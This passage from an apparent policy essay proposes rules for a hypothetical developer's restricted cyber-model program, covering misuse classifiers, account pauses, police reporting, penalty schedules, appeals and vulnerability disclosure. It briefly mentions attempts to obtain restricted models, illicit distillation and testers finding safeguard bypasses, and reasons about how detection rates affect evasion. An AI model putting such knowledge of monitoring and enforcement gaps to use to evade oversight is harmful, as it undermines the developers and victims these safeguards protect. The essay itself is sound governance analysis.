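These reports can't supply error rates for Halden's calculation, because they describe only what the companies caught. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected from a larger number of bans because it knew enough about them to assess them. That sample can't show how many attackers went unnoticed or how many honest users lost their accounts.

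The reports also mostly cover ordinary models. In the cases it described, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models except for one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model without permission. That is encouraging, though few people had access to the Mythos models, and skilled attackers may be the hardest to notice. Anthropic reports that groups have sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. One group seeking a pre-release Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days but never got the model.

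### Separate scales for severity and confidence

Severity is how much harm would follow if a suspicion were true, and confidence is how likely it is to be true. Combining them into one risk score, as many organizations would, hides the differences that the person deciding most needs to know about. A faint suspicion that somebody is attacking a hospital and solid proof that two colleagues shared a login might both score five out of ten, even though the suspected attack needs an urgent check and the shared login can be handled later by letter.

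Halden could rate severity from 1, for a broken rule that hurt nobody, to 4, for a threat to life or to a service that people's lives depend on. Each level should be several times worse than the one below, as in the draft scale Anthropic uses for safeguard bypasses. Three levels of confidence would be enough: possible (less likely than not), probable (more likely than not) and confirmed (at least 95% likely). In the example above, the classifier's flag alone makes misuse possible, and the second review makes it probable. A third check, as accurate and independent as the second, would raise the share of correct cases to over 99%.

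With separate scales, Halden can take temporary action on weak evidence of grave harm. Suppose a flag that is 8% likely to be right suggests that a user is about to disable a hospital's network, which would cause $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $800,000. Pausing the account for a day would cost an honest customer perhaps $20,000, and there is a 92% chance that the customer is honest, so the expected cost of a mistaken pause is $18,400. Halden should pause the account because that cost is far lower than the expected damage.

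A permanent ban is much harder to justify on the same evidence. If losing Lantern for good would cost an honest customer $2 million, the expected cost of a mistaken ban is $1.84 million. The ban would prevent little more damage than the pause, because the pause already blocks the user while an investigator checks. If the suspicion is right, Halden can still impose the ban a day later.

This argument holds only if the check happens. A pause that lasts three months harms an honest customer about as much as a ban, without anyone having to prove misuse. Halden's pauses should therefore expire after 72 hours unless a named person renews them on new evidence. They should also be as narrow as possible, since an incident responder who loses Lantern during an attack may be unable to protect the victim.

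The same reasoning can be abused, because anyone can justify a pause by imagining a large enough disaster. Halden should require a specific sign before pausing access, such as an identified target or a working exploit for a system the customer has no reason to touch. Every penetration tester in the program could be dangerous, so that possibility alone is not enough.

### When to tell the police

A developer can usually reverse a pause, but it can't take back a report to the police. The most closely examined decision about whether to make such a report involved ChatGPT, a public product, and a threat of violence.

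In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but didn't notify the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

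Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since found a second account belonging to the attacker. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Joveski (2026) relays an allegation that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice on making 3D-printed weapons in the months before the shooting. Whether or not that is true, a ban doesn't change what a person intends, and it can leave the developer knowing less about them. Whenever Halden bans someone over a threat to life, it should decide at the same time whether to tell the police.

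The word "imminent" was probably the weak point in OpenAI's threshold. People can describe violence for days without mentioning a date, and the lack of one is poor evidence that they have no plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account to the police. The basic test has barely changed. In April, OpenAI still promised in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers now have more freedom to infer that a risk is imminent, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases.

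OpenAI had apparently begun revising its criteria before the attack, since O'Leary dated the work with experts to several months before her letter. She didn't mention the company re-examining accounts it had banned under the old criteria. A developer that lowers its threshold should review the serious cases it recently closed, if it still has the records.

It is harder to say whether the June reviewers misjudged the evidence they had. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its interactions with the attacker, and that the company has gone to court to challenge the order. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the authorities. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors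 filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

There is a serious case against requiring companies to report more. Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* warns that companies afraid of liability would report ambiguous conversations, eroding privacy and trust. It also notes that the police had already seized guns from the household and that the owner had petitioned to get them back, so a report from OpenAI might not have told them much. The base-rate problem also applies. If 1,000 users a year wrote similar things and one went on to kill, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who wouldn't have hurt anyone.

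A report to the police can still be justified on weaker evidence than a conviction, but the right threshold depends partly on what the police do with reports. Preventing a massacre may justify 999 unnecessary visits if the police respond with a conversation and a check for weapons, but probably not if they respond with armed raids. A developer should therefore ask the police how they would respond before it sets a threshold.

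Canada's government has so far chosen transparency over a duty to report. Its Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require companies to disclose their criteria and processes for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that a chatbot would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service with a human available. This would give developers a useful response when the evidence doesn't justify calling the police. The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

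A legal duty might not have changed the outcome. The radio station CKOM reported that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said a legal standard would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI described. Developers can make stricter commitments than this. Anthropic keeps its discretion over suspensions, but it says in its general policy that it "will" report any child sexual abuse material it detects to the authorities.

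Halden's rules should say that it "will" make a report in three situations. It will tell the police about any credible risk of death or serious injury, even if the user has named no date, target or method. It will report a serious computer crime once it has confirmed the breach, or sooner if harm is in progress and the police could help stop it. It will also make any report the law requires. For threats to life, a trained reviewer and an outside expert should decide together on the same day. If there is no time for that, the on-call officer should decide alone. If the reviewer and the expert disagree, Halden should make the report, because a dispute between two qualified people suggests the risk is at least credible.

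### When to warn a victim

The threshold for warning a possible victim should be lower than the one for reporting a computer crime to the police. A report to the police usually names a suspect, who may be innocent. A warning to the competitor that somebody may be probing its appointment service doesn't need to name the engineer or the firm, and if it is wrong, the competitor's security team will have spent an afternoon investigating it unnecessarily.

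Halden could therefore warn the owner of a system as soon as it is more likely than not that somebody has broken into it or is trying to. If the owner is a hospital or a power company, Halden should warn it at a lower level of confidence, as long as there is a specific sign. Halden should give the owner what it needs to find the intruder, such as times, network addresses and the flaw involved, and say what it doesn't know. Developers often can't see what happened after an answer left their systems. OpenAI found conversations from one scam operation about victims losing thousands of dollars, but couldn't verify the losses.

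The customer should normally warn the owner, because it knows more about the test. Halden should warn the owner directly if the customer is under suspicion, can't be reached or hasn't given the warning within 24 hours. If harm is in progress, Halden should do so without waiting for the customer.

The police may ask Halden to delay a warning so that they can watch the intruder. Halden could agree to a delay of up to 72 hours, but only if the request is in writing and nobody's safety depends on the warning. It should also choose its contact carefully, because a message to the victim's general security mailbox could reach the intruder if the intruder is one of the victim's own administrators.

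## Fixing the consequences in advance

After Halden confirms a breach, it must decide what the customer will lose. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly wait until a case arises to decide this, keeping the response in their "sole discretion". A customer who reads both sets of terms still can't tell whether lending out a login would lead to a warning or the loss of the account. With a consequence schedule, customers can find this out before anyone breaks a rule.

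### Discretion or a schedule

The best argument for discretion is that nobody can list every breach beforehand. The people who accessed Mythos Preview without permission in April used it to build simple websites, and a list of penalties written with attackers in mind might not have covered that. Discretion also lets a developer consider the circumstances. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has broken rules before.

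A schedule can also help people who want to evade the rules. A user who knows that the third breach brings a suspension may feel free to commit two. And if selling access to outsiders earns a firm $100,000 and the penalty is always a two-week suspension, some firms will treat the suspension as a business expense.

A penalty deters only people who expect it, and terms that leave penalties to the provider's "sole discretion" give customers little basis for expecting any particular one. A fixed schedule of penalties also makes it more likely that two firms that did the same thing will be treated the same.

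But the main reason to prefer a schedule is that the developer will be tempted to excuse breaches. When Halden's largest customer breaks the terms, the sales team will have plausible reasons for leniency, and a developer with full discretion can accept them without breaking a promise. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a party that fails to use a right, or delays using it, doesn't give it up. This standard and sensible clause also means the developer can let a breach pass without losing its legal rights. If Halden has published a schedule, though, it has to break its own rule to spare the customer.

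A schedule therefore seems the better default. Halden can make it less useful to evaders by keeping its detection methods private. It can also end access for any deliberate breach, so that customers can't decide that a lesser penalty is worth accepting. Halden should keep discretion for emergencies and unforeseen breaches. Any other departure from the schedule, harsher or milder, should require written reasons from a manager outside sales.

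### Rules that already apply themselves

A few penalties are already automatic. For example, an organization that exceeds its seat limit in one of Anthropic's upper tiers loses access in every workspace. Nobody has to investigate, and no account manager has to confront a client. The rule is crude, since 75 approved testers lose access when an administrator adds a 76th, but the organization can regain access the same day by removing one person.

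OpenAI is stricter with individuals in Daybreak. They can lose their approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. Fixing the problem doesn't restore their access, so they have to verify their identity again and reapply, and they may still be rejected. This seems too harsh for somebody who changed a setting by mistake.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes something closer to a schedule of penalties, currently used for risky biology and chemistry requests. An organization whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single user after a high-confidence violation, but says it currently has no way to unblock that user. Halden shouldn't impose any penalty it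 can't reverse, because some of its decisions will be wrong.

For security work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access when suspicious activity passes thresholds that OpenAI doesn't publish. If the customer attaches a code to each request that identifies the user who made it, OpenAI may cut off only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Without the codes, OpenAI may cut off the whole organization. Halden should require the codes from every member so that it doesn't have to punish 100 people for what one of them did.

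Google's *Additional usage policies* lists four responses to violations by users of its Gemini models: an email to discuss the problem, usage limits, a temporary suspension and, for serious violations, permanent closure. Klyman quotes Chinese rules from 2023 that list much the same measures. Both lists put the measures in order but mostly don't match them to particular breaches, so the developer still chooses which to apply first.

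The automatic rules cover things software can count, such as seats and security keys. Serving customers without approval is much more serious. Anthropic calls it "grounds for removal from the program", but the company still decides whether to remove anyone.

### When a penalty deters

A customer that weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule only if breaking it costs more, on average, than it brings in:

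chance of detection × chance of action × loss > gain

Suppose a security firm in Halden's program could make $100,000 by selling Lantern access to outsiders, but would lose $500,000 in business if Halden expelled it. Halden detects 30% of such sales. If it acts on 50% of those it detects, the firm's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $75,000, which is less than it would make by selling. If Halden acts on 90%, the expected loss rises to $135,000. The firm can expect to lose money on resale once Halden acts on more than two thirds of the sales it detects.

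A harsher penalty may not make up for Halden's weak enforcement, because people hesitate to impose penalties that seem excessive. If Halden doubled the loss to $1 million but then acted only one time in five, the expected loss would fall to $60,000. Favoritism also lowers the expected loss. If Halden acted against its biggest customers only one time in ten, their expected loss would be $15,000, and the rule would restrain only small firms.

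Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because a firm compares the cost of breaking a rule with the cost of obeying it. If an obedient firm has a 10% chance of wrongly losing $500,000, obeying costs it $50,000 on average. Breaking the rule costs $135,000, which is only $85,000 more, so a firm that gains $100,000 by breaking it is still $15,000 better off. A good appeals process reduces wrongful penalties, which makes the rules more effective as well as fairer.

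The formula treats a firm as a single person, but the engineer who breaks a rule may bear almost none of the firm's loss and may be planning to leave anyway. A penalty on the firm works mainly by giving its managers a reason to supervise, so the schedule also needs penalties for individuals, such as losing access at every member organization.

The schedule can deter firms that will still want Lantern and a good reputation next year, but it doesn't work on a one-time attacker. Suppose a criminal spends $2,000 on a shell company to get into the program and expects to make $1 million from a single working exploit. Even if Halden caught and expelled every such attacker, each would lose only $2,000. Prison might deter some of them, but only those the police can find and reach. Halden has to stop them beforehand with its admission checks and classifiers, or with an emergency pause once an attack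 begins.

### A schedule for Halden

Suppose Lantern has a defensive tier and an offensive one. Halden looks up the breach in the table below and applies the response beside it. A customer that commits another breach within 12 months gets the next response down the table, ending with termination. Every response requires a breach that meets the evidence ladder's definition of confirmed.

| Response | What brings it | Timing | Way back |
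|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An honest mistake that harmed nobody, such as testing one server too many or reporting a change late | Halden writes within two business days of confirming the breach; the customer fixes the cause within ten | The warning lapses after 12 months |
| Tier reduction | Testing someone else's system without an authorization record; carelessness about a security duty; failure to fix the cause of a warning | 60 days | Automatic, if the customer has fixed the cause |
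| Suspension | Knowingly sharing logins; concealing a suspected theft beyond the 72-hour deadline; refusing to hand over logs | 90 days, for the team involved, or for the whole firm if its managers knew | A new review of the application, within ten business days |
| Termination | Deliberate misuse; unapproved resale; a false application; destroying evidence | The day Halden confirms the breach | A new application after two years |
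| Notice to other developers | Any termination for a deliberate breach | Once an appeal has failed or the time for one has run out | The notice expires after two years |
| Legal action | A deliberate breach that caused losses; continued use or resale after termination | Halden decides within 30 days whether to sue | A settlement or judgment |

Tier reduction is a useful penalty because it takes away the dangerous capabilities and leaves the rest. At OpenAI, for example, an organization moved from Daybreak Red to Daybreak Blue would lose the specialized cyber models but could still use GPT-6 Sol with looser safeguards for defensive work. A firm already in Halden's defensive tier can't move down, so for 60 days it would receive only finished reports from Lantern.

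This would happen to the hospital-software firm, which had no authorization record for its engineer's scan of a competitor's product. The firm could still have its own code checked, so hospitals that use its software would keep that protection. The engineer would lose their login for the same 60 days.

An emergency pause isn't a penalty and doesn't count against the customer later. If it did, officers would wait for more certainty and use it too late.

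Customers that report their own breaches should get the next milder response, or no penalty if the breach would have brought only a warning. Halden detects three in ten breaches of some kinds, so it depends on customers to report the others. This reduction shouldn't apply to deliberate breaches, because a firm could then profit from one for a year and confess to get a milder response.

### Three incidents

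The competitor later agrees to let the hospital-software firm test its appointment service on two servers. Halfway through, an engineer also tests a third server, which the competitor added the week before and which isn't in the authorization record. The extra test breaks nothing, and the firm notices it in its logs and tells both Halden and the competitor the next morning.

The schedule prescribes a warning for this mistake, but Halden imposes no penalty because the firm reported it. Halden does ask the firm to fix the cause, for instance by having its network block any address the record doesn't list. Suspending the firm would teach other members to keep quiet about small mistakes. The earlier scan still counts, so if Halden had found the third server itself within 12 months of that scan, the firm would have faced tier reduction instead of a warning.

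The second incident starts at 11 on a Friday night. A thief has stolen an API key from a bank in the defensive tier and is using it to look for a way into a clinic's patient records. A classifier flags the requests, and the on-call officer pauses that key within the hour, while the bank's other users keep working. Halden warns the clinic. On Saturday the bank confirms that the requests came from a country where it has no staff, and by Monday the bank has a new credential.

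OpenAI's rule that customers are responsible for all use of their credentials is a poor guide to who deserves a penalty, though it may be a reasonable way to decide who pays the clinic. If the bank followed the key rules and reported the theft on time, Halden should not penalize it. If the key was four months old in a program that requires weekly replacement, the bank was careless, and its access drops to finished reports for 60 days. If its managers knew about the theft for a week and said nothing, the whole bank faces suspension.

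In the third incident, a security firm has approval to run Lantern for clients and send them finished reports. The firm adds a chat window that lets clients prompt the model directly, and sells access to 50 of them for $2,000 each. One client mentions the service to Halden's support desk. An investigator finds the firm's brochure online and sees in Halden's records that requests came from dozens of companies' networks. The firm says it thought its approval covered the chat window, but the approval letter allows only reports that the firm's staff have reviewed. A second investigator confirms the breach, and Halden ends the firm's access that day.

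Halden's contract has to permit this. Under Anthropic's general commercial terms, a party must give 30 days' notice to end the contract for a material breach, and the other side can prevent termination by fixing the breach in that time. Anthropic can suspend a customer sooner, and it can end the contract without a breach on 30 days' notice. But if termination for breach were Halden's only remedy, the security firm could collect fees for 29 days, take down the chat window and stay in the program. The contract should therefore list the breaches that a customer can't cure.

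Halden also sues for the $100,000 gain. If it can usually recover that money, an expelled firm loses $600,000 instead of $500,000, and the expected loss from resale rises to $162,000.

The schedule would be harder to apply if the culprit were Halden's largest reseller, with hundreds of innocent customers. Their dependence on the reseller would be the best excuse for leniency. Halden would still cut off the reseller on the first day, but it can remove that excuse by giving the customers temporary Halden accounts for 30 days while it reviews their applications.

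### Appeals and reinstatement

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an ordinary business customer whose 60 employees reportedly relied on Claude for their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't explain in its message which rule Belo had broken, and offered only an online form for responding. Belo's chief executive complained publicly, and the company regained access after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was a false positive. It isn't clear whether the publicity led Anthropic to restore access, but other users said they had been submitting the same form for months without success.

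OpenAI also sets no deadline for deciding appeals, although its suspension emails include an appeal link. ConductAtlas' *Access Termination and Appeals Process*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, notes the same gap in OpenAI's usage policies. Security users who lose access under the cyber checks can contact support if they need it back before a seven-day period ends, but an answer that takes eight days comes too late to help.

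Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* admits that the company expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic provides a form for them and for approved users whose legitimate work it blocks. The admission is welcome, but a wrongly suspended business customer has few other options. Under the commercial terms, the customer must spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute before going to arbitration, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension.

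Halden should tell the customer which clause it broke, on which account and when, and show it the evidence except where that would reveal how detection works. The customer then has ten business days to appeal. Someone who had no part in the first decision reviews the appeal and rules within five business days, or within 24 hours if the customer runs an essential service or is dealing with an attack. A warning or tier reduction is on hold until the ruling, while a suspension or termination stays in force.

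The rules should also state what happens if Halden misses its own deadline. A warning or tier reduction should lapse. A suspension or termination can't safely lapse, because the customer may be dangerous, so the case should go to an outside arbitrator whom both sides accepted when they signed the contract.

Customers also need a quick way to regain access when they lose it because of the developer's mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply under its current requirements, without promising to readmit them. If the fault had let in people whom OpenAI hadn't properly checked, removing them was reasonable. But they had done nothing wrong, and OpenAI should at least have given them a date by which it would decide on their new applications.

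In such cases Halden should decide within two business days and refund the fees for the time lost. Paying for all the business a customer lost would be fairer still, but the on-call officer might then hesitate to pause an account during an attack.

### Telling other developers

Expulsion costs a firm much less if it can buy an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose switching to a rival would reduce the security firm's loss from $500,000 to $150,000. Even if Halden acted nine times in ten, the expected loss would be $40,500, and resale would be profitable again. A shared exclusion list, through which developers tell each other whom they have expelled, could restore most of the original loss.

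Developers already exchange some information about misuse. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence from the operations it disrupted this year with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A shared exclusion list would need more regular arrangements and somebody to run it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. FINRA can bar a broker from the industry, and it publishes disciplinary records and guidelines on penalties. An AI body with similar powers could keep an exclusion list and perhaps a common schedule of penalties.

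A shared list also multiplies the harm of a mistake, because every developer might refuse a firm that was listed wrongly. Halden treats a breach as confirmed when it is at least 95% likely, so if it listed 40 firms, as many as two might be innocent. Halden's schedule therefore delays the notice until after the customer's appeal, which is another check on the evidence.

Competition law often forbids rivals to agree that none of them will serve a particular customer, so Halden's notice should state facts and leave each developer to make its own decision. It should give the firm's name and owners, the clause it broke, the date and the result of any appeal. Naming the owners makes it harder for them to return under a new company name. The firm should also get a copy of the notice.

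The appeal could take three weeks, which is long enough for the expelled firm to apply elsewhere. Halden can reduce this risk by immediately sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the network addresses involved, without naming the customer.

### Cutting off a hospital or a power company

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for people who defend essential services. If programs like this succeed, more hospitals and power companies will rely on restricted models, and cutting off a hospital or power company will do more harm to patients and households who broke no rule.

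Suppose a power company uses Lantern to find flaws in its control systems. One of its testers knowingly shares a login with a friend outside the company, and a manager knows. Under the schedule, the whole company faces a 90-day suspension. If the suspension raised the chance of a successful attack on the grid by one percentage point, and such an attack would cost $200 million, the expected harm would be $2 million. Halden could instead bar the tester and the manager, and have another approved firm run Lantern for the company. If this arrangement left a 1-in-1,000 chance of further misuse costing $50 million, the expected harm would be $50,000.

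The numbers are invented, but the gap is wide enough that keeping the protection in place would usually be right, unless the company's leaders had ordered an attack or an intruder controlled its network and could read the reports. In those cases, Halden has to stop the service until someone trustworthy can receive the results.

Essential services shouldn't be exempt from the schedule, because a hospital that knew Halden would never act against it would have little reason to supervise its staff. Halden can replace suspension or termination with supervised service at the customer's expense, and the people responsible would lose their access. If supervision cost $400,000, and Halden again detected 30% of breaches and acted on 90% of those, the expected loss would be $108,000, slightly more than a gain of $100,000.

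For less serious cases, Halden could send the customer's riskier requests to a weaker model. OpenAI already does this with some flagged requests, and its *Cyber Safety* explains that the request logs show which model answered. Users should always be able to tell which model answered, because a hospital's security team might otherwise mistake a weaker model's failure to find a flaw for evidence that the system is safe.

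Supervised service works only if an approved firm is ready to take over. Halden and the hospital should choose one when the hospital joins, because reviewing a new firm could take weeks and an emergency pause can begin within an hour.

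## Handling discovered flaws and safeguard bypasses: what responsible disclosure teaches

A customer can follow all of Halden's rules and still end up with dangerous knowledge. Lantern may reveal a flaw in software that thousands of other companies run, or one of the customer's testers may find a safeguard bypass. Someone then has to tell the people who can fix the problem before an attacker finds it too. Those people may be slow to act or may prefer to keep the problem secret. Security researchers have long dealt with this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

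### Why a fixed deadline works

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. The maker acknowledges the report, checks the flaw and writes a patch, and the finder then publishes the details so that other defenders can learn from them. If the maker misses the deadline for a patch, the finder publishes anyway. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products.

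Until November 2026, Project Zero's rules left makers little to negotiate. If a maker fixed a flaw in time, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. A maker that had nearly finished a fix could get 14 extra days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was seven days, because secrecy no longer protected users from them. If a maker refused to fix a flaw, Project Zero published the details without waiting, which gave makers a reason to read reports carefully before dismissing them.

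Before adopting a 90-day deadline, researchers at Google's Project Zero had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. A maker that controls the date loses little by waiting, since its customers don't know about the flaw. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and makers had fixed 95.5% of them in time. This is a large improvement over the earlier policy, though some of it might have happened anyway, and a report from Google carries more weight than one from a stranger.

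The deadline changed makers' behavior because they believed Project Zero would enforce it. The team had extended it in only 10 of about 2,100 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days. It had also published 95 unpatched flaws. The team defends publishing them by arguing that its reports usually cover only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws without help. That argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of the remaining work.

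AI has also made long deadlines more dangerous. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The deadline is 90 days for now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Attackers with AI models are more likely to find the same flaw during the wait, and they can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with makers about whether each one counts as fixed.

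A simple calculation shows when a shorter deadline helps. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw in any month, and makers fix flaws on the last permitted day. With a 90-day deadline, attackers find 49% of the flaws before the fix. With a 30-day deadline, they find only 20%, but every flaw the maker hasn't fixed by then becomes public. If publication always helps attackers, the shorter deadline is better only when makers can meet it for at least 64% of flaws. If attackers had only a 2% chance each month, makers would have to meet the 30-day deadline for at least 96% of flaws.

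Makers raised two other objections when Project Zero consulted them. Engineers might fix the flaws that have a deadline before worse ones that don't, and a maker that can't meet a deadline may stop trying. Both are reasons to shorten the period gradually, as Project Zero is doing.

Other companies often build the maker's software into their own products, and they can't prepare for a fix they don't know is coming. Project Zero therefore introduced an early notice (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

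People who find flaws also need protection, because testing a product can break a contract or a law. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules, so its value depends on those rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises a prompt evaluation of good-faith reports but requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws "at all times", which gives them little reassurance when it is unclear what the law allows.

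### Flaws found with a restricted model

After Glasswing's partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic said that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. The company's separate search of open-source software gives the fullest public count of how far flaws get. These are the figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
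|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received, including 3,225 sent without the firms' review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws they had heard about. Many reports were recent, so that share should rise. But up to 4,100 flaws that the firms had confirmed hadn't reached maintainers at all, partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. (Some turned out to be known already.)

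Anthropic has struggled to meet its own disclosure deadline. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were still overdue, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. The same announcement shortened the limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports Anthropic sends on 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws had already missed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

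The leniency is understandable, because many of these maintainers are volunteers and Anthropic sent them more than twice as many reports in a year as Project Zero had sent under its deadline by July 2025. But each extension gives the next maintainer less reason to believe the deadline, and shortening it won't speed up repairs if nobody believes it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes some sensible ways to reduce the burden on maintainers. The company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and suggests a patch where it can. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. However, pacing delays some reports. If Halden had 100 flaws to report to a project that could fix ten a month, sending them all with a 30-day deadline would mean publishing 90 unfixed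 flaws. If it sent ten a month instead, the maintainer wouldn't learn of the last ten for nine months, and attackers might find them in the meantime. Halden should send the worst flaws first, with patches, and start each report's deadline only when it sends that report.

Anthropic also publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash. However, the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published. An independent archive of the list would provide dates that don't depend on those records.

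These policies cover flaws that the developer finds. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, including those found by its AI agents. When a customer finds a flaw, the customer's contract determines what happens next, and Glasswing handled this badly at first.

### The Glasswing confidentiality rule

Anthropic at first required Glasswing partners to keep their discoveries confidential. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the partners had asked for this. Their request was reasonable, because a company is easier to attack while outsiders know about its unfixed flaws. But the same secrecy can endanger other companies. Suppose the hospital-software firm, scanning its own code with Lantern, finds a flaw in an open-source library that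 its competitors also use. If its contract forbade it to share findings, it could fix its own copy but could not warn its competitors, and the hospitals using their software would remain exposed.

Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes a May 2026 letter in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, told Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Around the same time, Anthropic revised its agreements to let partners share findings with security teams at other companies, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure practices.

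The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* objects that the 40 to 50 partners still see what the model finds before everyone else. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, argues more broadly that Anthropic was behaving like a regulator by setting the terms of disclosure and access. The new rule doesn't answer either criticism. It does remove the worst feature of the old one, but permission to warn others isn't a duty to do so, and a busy company may fix its own copy and move on. Halden's usage terms could therefore include this clause:

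> A customer that uses Lantern to find a flaw in someone else's software must report it to the maintainer within five business days. It may publish the details 30 days after the report if the flaw is serious, and 45 days after it otherwise. If attackers are already using the flaw, the customer may publish the details seven days after the report. The customer may extend a deadline once, by up to 14 days, if the maintainer is close to a fix. It must not publish a working exploit until 30 days after a fix is available. Nothing in this contract prevents the customer from warning the maintainer, affected organizations or the authorities at any time.

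The last sentence should override every other confidentiality term, including any in a reseller's contract. Penetration testers will usually also have promised secrecy to a client, so they should agree with the client before the test on how they will report flaws in other companies' products.

Halden can't easily tell whether customers comply, because it may not know what they found. It could ask them to send a hash of each finding on the day they confirm it. If a flaw later caused damage, the hash would show how long the customer had known about it. A customer that wanted to hide a finding could send nothing, so the clause mostly helps honest firms whose managers would otherwise hesitate.

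### A weakness that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to write a patch. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) described a case where that may be impossible. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code won't remove them. Users have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. According to the companies, the new standards don't share the weaknesses.

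The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

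Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat. This is useful confirmation from outside the companies, though the centre relied on a briefing from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

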